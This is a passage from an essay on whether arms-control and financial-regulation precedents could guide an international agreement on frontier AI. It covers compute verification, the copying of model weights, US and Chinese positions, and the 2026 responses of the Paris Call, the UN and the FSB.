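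| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other remote monitoring |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against missiles | Satellites and other remote monitoring |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections, with monitors outside a missile plant in each country |
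| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules | Inspections and exchanges of data |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Up to 18 inspections a year |

Each side gained predictability. The Soviet Union had more launchers than the United States in 1972 and was still building, so the Americans got a halt to that growth, while the Soviets got recognition as an equal. Both avoided an expensive contest in missile defence, in which every new defensive system would have given the other side a reason to build more missiles.

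The 1972 agreement also shows how a limit can fail to cover what matters. It capped launchers but not warheads, and both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile. A country with 1,000 missiles could increase its warheads from 1,000 to 10,000 without breaking the agreement. Both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads during the 1970s, and deep cuts came only after the Cold War had begun to wind down.

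Non-proliferation has a better record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not fully explain this, because American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan also gave them less reason to build nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

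The arms control regime that Lagarde cited as a precedent had weakened by the time she spoke. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor in place. These setbacks don't undo half a century of restraint, but they show that such agreements last only while both sides want them.

The timing of the early agreements is another difficulty. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the plan would have stopped its programme while the Americans still had their weapons. The two countries agreed to limit their arsenals only after they had reached rough equality and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened them both. Lagarde was asking a country that believes it is ahead to make an agreement before any comparable crisis.

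### Could anyone check an AI agreement?

A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose. A data centre is also visible from space, but satellite images cannot show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or running a shopping website.

The best reply is that training a frontier model still takes a great deal of equipment. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days, if each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed. Including cooling, the chips might use 45 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small town. Very few companies can make such chips, so governments could keep a register of the chips and let inspectors visit the places where many are in use.

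But the number of chips needed keeps falling. If better methods cut it to a fifth each year, the same training would take about 6,400 chips after one year and 1,300 after two. A limit on computing power could then fail as the limit on launchers did, because developers would get more capability out of each permitted chip. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly, and each reduction would affect more ordinary businesses.

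Cheating on an AI agreement would also be quicker. Suppose inspectors visit every three months and have a 50% chance of noticing a violation each time. A country that needs two years to build a secret missile base would face eight visits and have about a 0.4% chance of escaping notice. A company that needs three months to train a forbidden model would face one visit and have a 50% chance. Inspectors would need to monitor chips almost continuously, which few governments would welcome in data centres that also handle military work.

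Arms control failed to stop the Soviet Union from making biological weapons. The Soviets signed the 1972 convention that banned them, then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. The convention had no inspection system, since a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. AI is more like biology than missiles in this respect.

Governments can still start with part of the problem. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. An AI agreement could likewise start with promises that are easier to check, such as letting outside experts test a model before its release, and leave secret military models for later. Such an agreement would do little about attacks by states, but it could hinder criminals.

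### Companies, customers and copies

Governments owned the nuclear weapons they negotiated over, while private companies develop the leading AI models. Those companies can move staff abroad, compete for customers and lobby against rules, but their governments can still bind them. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors into commercial chemical plants, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. The June order showed that Washington can make a developer switch off a model in an evening.

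AI companies might even support a treaty. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) examined voluntary commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers made in September. Such a commitment puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals are bound by it too, so some developers may prefer a treaty to acting alone. They may also have selfish reasons, since strict rules can keep new competitors out. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) took Anthropic's warning about AI seriously but did not accept it as a cover for entrenching American developers or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

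Civilian use is a harder problem. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, but they are measurably different from weapons. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while weapons normally use about 90%. AI has no such gap, because a model that can find flaws for a bank to repair can also find them for an attacker. Any limit strict enough to make a model useless to criminals could make it much less useful to banks' security teams.

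An agreement could get around this by regulating who uses a model. Developers already offer their most capable security models to selected organisations first, and governments could agree on common rules for choosing those organisations. This is close to the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries accept inspections and keep the right to civilian technology. An AI treaty could promise Europe access that now depends on an official in Washington. The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests some caution, though. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed a group to restrict sales of sensitive technology, and some treaty members complained that the exporters were taking back what the treaty had promised them.

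The comparison is weakest when it comes to copying. A country that wants highly enriched uranium usually needs years and thousands of centrifuges. An AI model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) takes up about one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. It fits on a portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it in under 15 minutes. Nobody can recall a model after its developer has published it or a thief has shared it.

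Even so, delay has some value. If defenders repair a tenth of the remaining serious flaws each month, 66% are left after four months and 35% after ten. An agreement that kept a new capability from criminals for ten months instead of four would almost halve the number of flaws they could use. Non-proliferation has often worked this way too, by making a bomb slower and more expensive to obtain, but not impossible.

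Two governments negotiated SALT I, whereas dozens of companies in several countries train capable AI models. An agreement would not need all of them at first, because only a few can reach the frontier and most of those are American or Chinese. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also began without China and France, which joined in 1992. But companies behind the frontier made the cheap models that soon matched Claude Mythos on simpler security tests. An agreement among the leaders would have to bring in such companies quickly, or it would restrain only the most careful developers.

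### What Washington and Beijing have said

*Winning the Race*, the American government's plan for AI published in July 2025, treated global dominance in AI as a matter of national security and proposed to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI rules. That September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

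The administration supported some forms of cooperation. The plan's goals included having allies adopt American AI and match American export controls. The same week Kratsios spoke, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the biological weapons ban with the help of an AI verification system. Washington has supported non-proliferation, but mainly through controls that it can impose and lift itself.

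China has been much more willing to talk about global governance. In a 2023 initiative, it said that all countries had an equal right to develop AI, that people should keep control of it, and that nobody should use technological monopolies or exclusive groups to hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. These positions also serve China's interests, since the barriers it most wants removed are American controls on advanced chips.

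The United States could let China have chips in exchange for inspections, much as countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and get reactors. But American officials attribute much of their lead to China's shortage of chips, so they would be giving up a measurable advantage for a promise they can't fully check. China might suspect the inspectors of looking for commercial secrets.

A week before Lagarde's Venice speech, the economics commentator Wolf (2026) argued in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* that a "technological disarmament pact" between the United States and China would make everyone feel more secure. The closest the two countries have come is a November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was easy to accept because neither country wanted to hand that decision to AI,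 and it included no way to check compliance.

All these official statements predate Claude Mythos, and the June order shows that the US government now considers some models dangerous enough to control. This change could make American officials more interested in an agreement, or more confident that they can manage without one.

### Appeals without limits

The international responses of 2026 are much weaker than a treaty. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta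 did not sign.

The shared alerts could still be useful. If one developer reported that criminals had found a way around its safeguards, the others could check their own models the same day. This works even with few members, and a company that stays out loses some of the benefit.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal covers far more countries than the Paris Call, but his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. Negotiators took about three years to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty after serious talks began, and they could rely on an existing inspection agency.

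Financial institutions have concentrated on preparation. By June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) had called for stronger safeguards, The Next Web reported, and in August it raised the subject in a letter to the G20 group of large economies. The United States, whose government Lagarde most needed to persuade, held the G20 presidency in 2026. But the FSB can only recommend measures, and the finance ministries and central banks that belong to it do not control AI developers.

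The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, has sounded as alarmed as Lagarde. In June she warned that Mythos-class AI "can be used to destroy the financial system". In Brussels, she called for more international cooperation and investment in cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *IMF chief calls for stronger cooperation on AI-related cybersecurity risks*.

But her remedy is more modest than Lagarde's. At the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok in October, she said AI's risks might exceed its opportunities without adequate safeguards and an ethical framework, and she backed a mix of industry self-regulation and input from key governments, as AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026) reported. Such an arrangement would be easier to start than a treaty, but the companies would be partly checking themselves. Central Banking's *Georgieva*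 (2026) contrasted her ambivalence with the cautious optimism of Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, and the bullishness of Anthropic's policy chief, who also spoke about AI around the meetings.

### Is financial cooperation a closer model?

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 countries rebuilt financial regulation without a treaty. They set up the FSB in 2009. A committee of central banks and supervisors in Basel then agreed on stricter rules for banks. It raised the minimum for the highest-quality capital from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, plus a buffer of 2.5%. The FSB also began publishing a list of about 30 banks whose failure could damage the world economy, and those banks must hold extra capital.

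The Basel standards don't bind countries in international law. Each government writes them into its own rules, and experts from other countries publish a judgement on the result. In 2014 the Basel Committee judged the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", which was embarrassing for a region that had helped to write the standards, but the EU faced no penalty. The last part of the package, agreed in 2017, was due to apply from 2022, a deadline later moved to 2023, and the United States missed both dates.

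The system works as well as it does because banks want to do business abroad. Foreign supervisors can be stricter with a bank if they distrust its home country's rules, and investors may charge a weak bank more for funding. AI developers also want foreign customers, which gives the EU some influence over them. Supervisors lack this influence over criminal groups and intelligence services, which do not care about their approval.

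Financial cooperation is therefore much better suited to dealing with many banks' dependence on the same few AI suppliers than to the rest of Lagarde's problem. This dependence looks a lot like banks' dependence on a few very large banks before 2008. Authorities could list the most important suppliers, compare how much each country relies on them and plan together for a failure. They already do this for the largest banks, through groups that bring together each bank's main supervisors. But authorities do not always follow these plans in a crisis. When Credit Suisse was collapsing in 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it down but arranged a takeover by UBS instead.

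Regulators can also agree on how banks should prepare without knowing what any model can do. Nobody has to inspect a data centre to enforce a rule that a bank must restore payments within a day. This is a large advantage over arms control, especially because central bankers who met in Sintra in the summer expected AI to create problems they could not yet imagine, according to Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026).

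Such rules would not limit the supply of dangerous models. If attackers' tools improve faster than banks can, better preparation would only slow the losses, and governments would still need some agreement on the models themselves. The FSB and the Basel Committee could not negotiate it because their members have no authority over export controls, military AI or most AI developers.

Unlike the Paris Call, they do both include American and Chinese authorities. In 2025 the FSB finished a common format for financial firms to report cyberattacks and other operational incidents. Its members could agree to use it to warn one another within hours when AI-driven attacks hit a payment system, which would be close to the "minimum viable" cooperation that Lagarde proposed in Bologna. Even that might need approval from security agencies, which often prefer to keep quiet about an attack while they investigate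 who was behind it.
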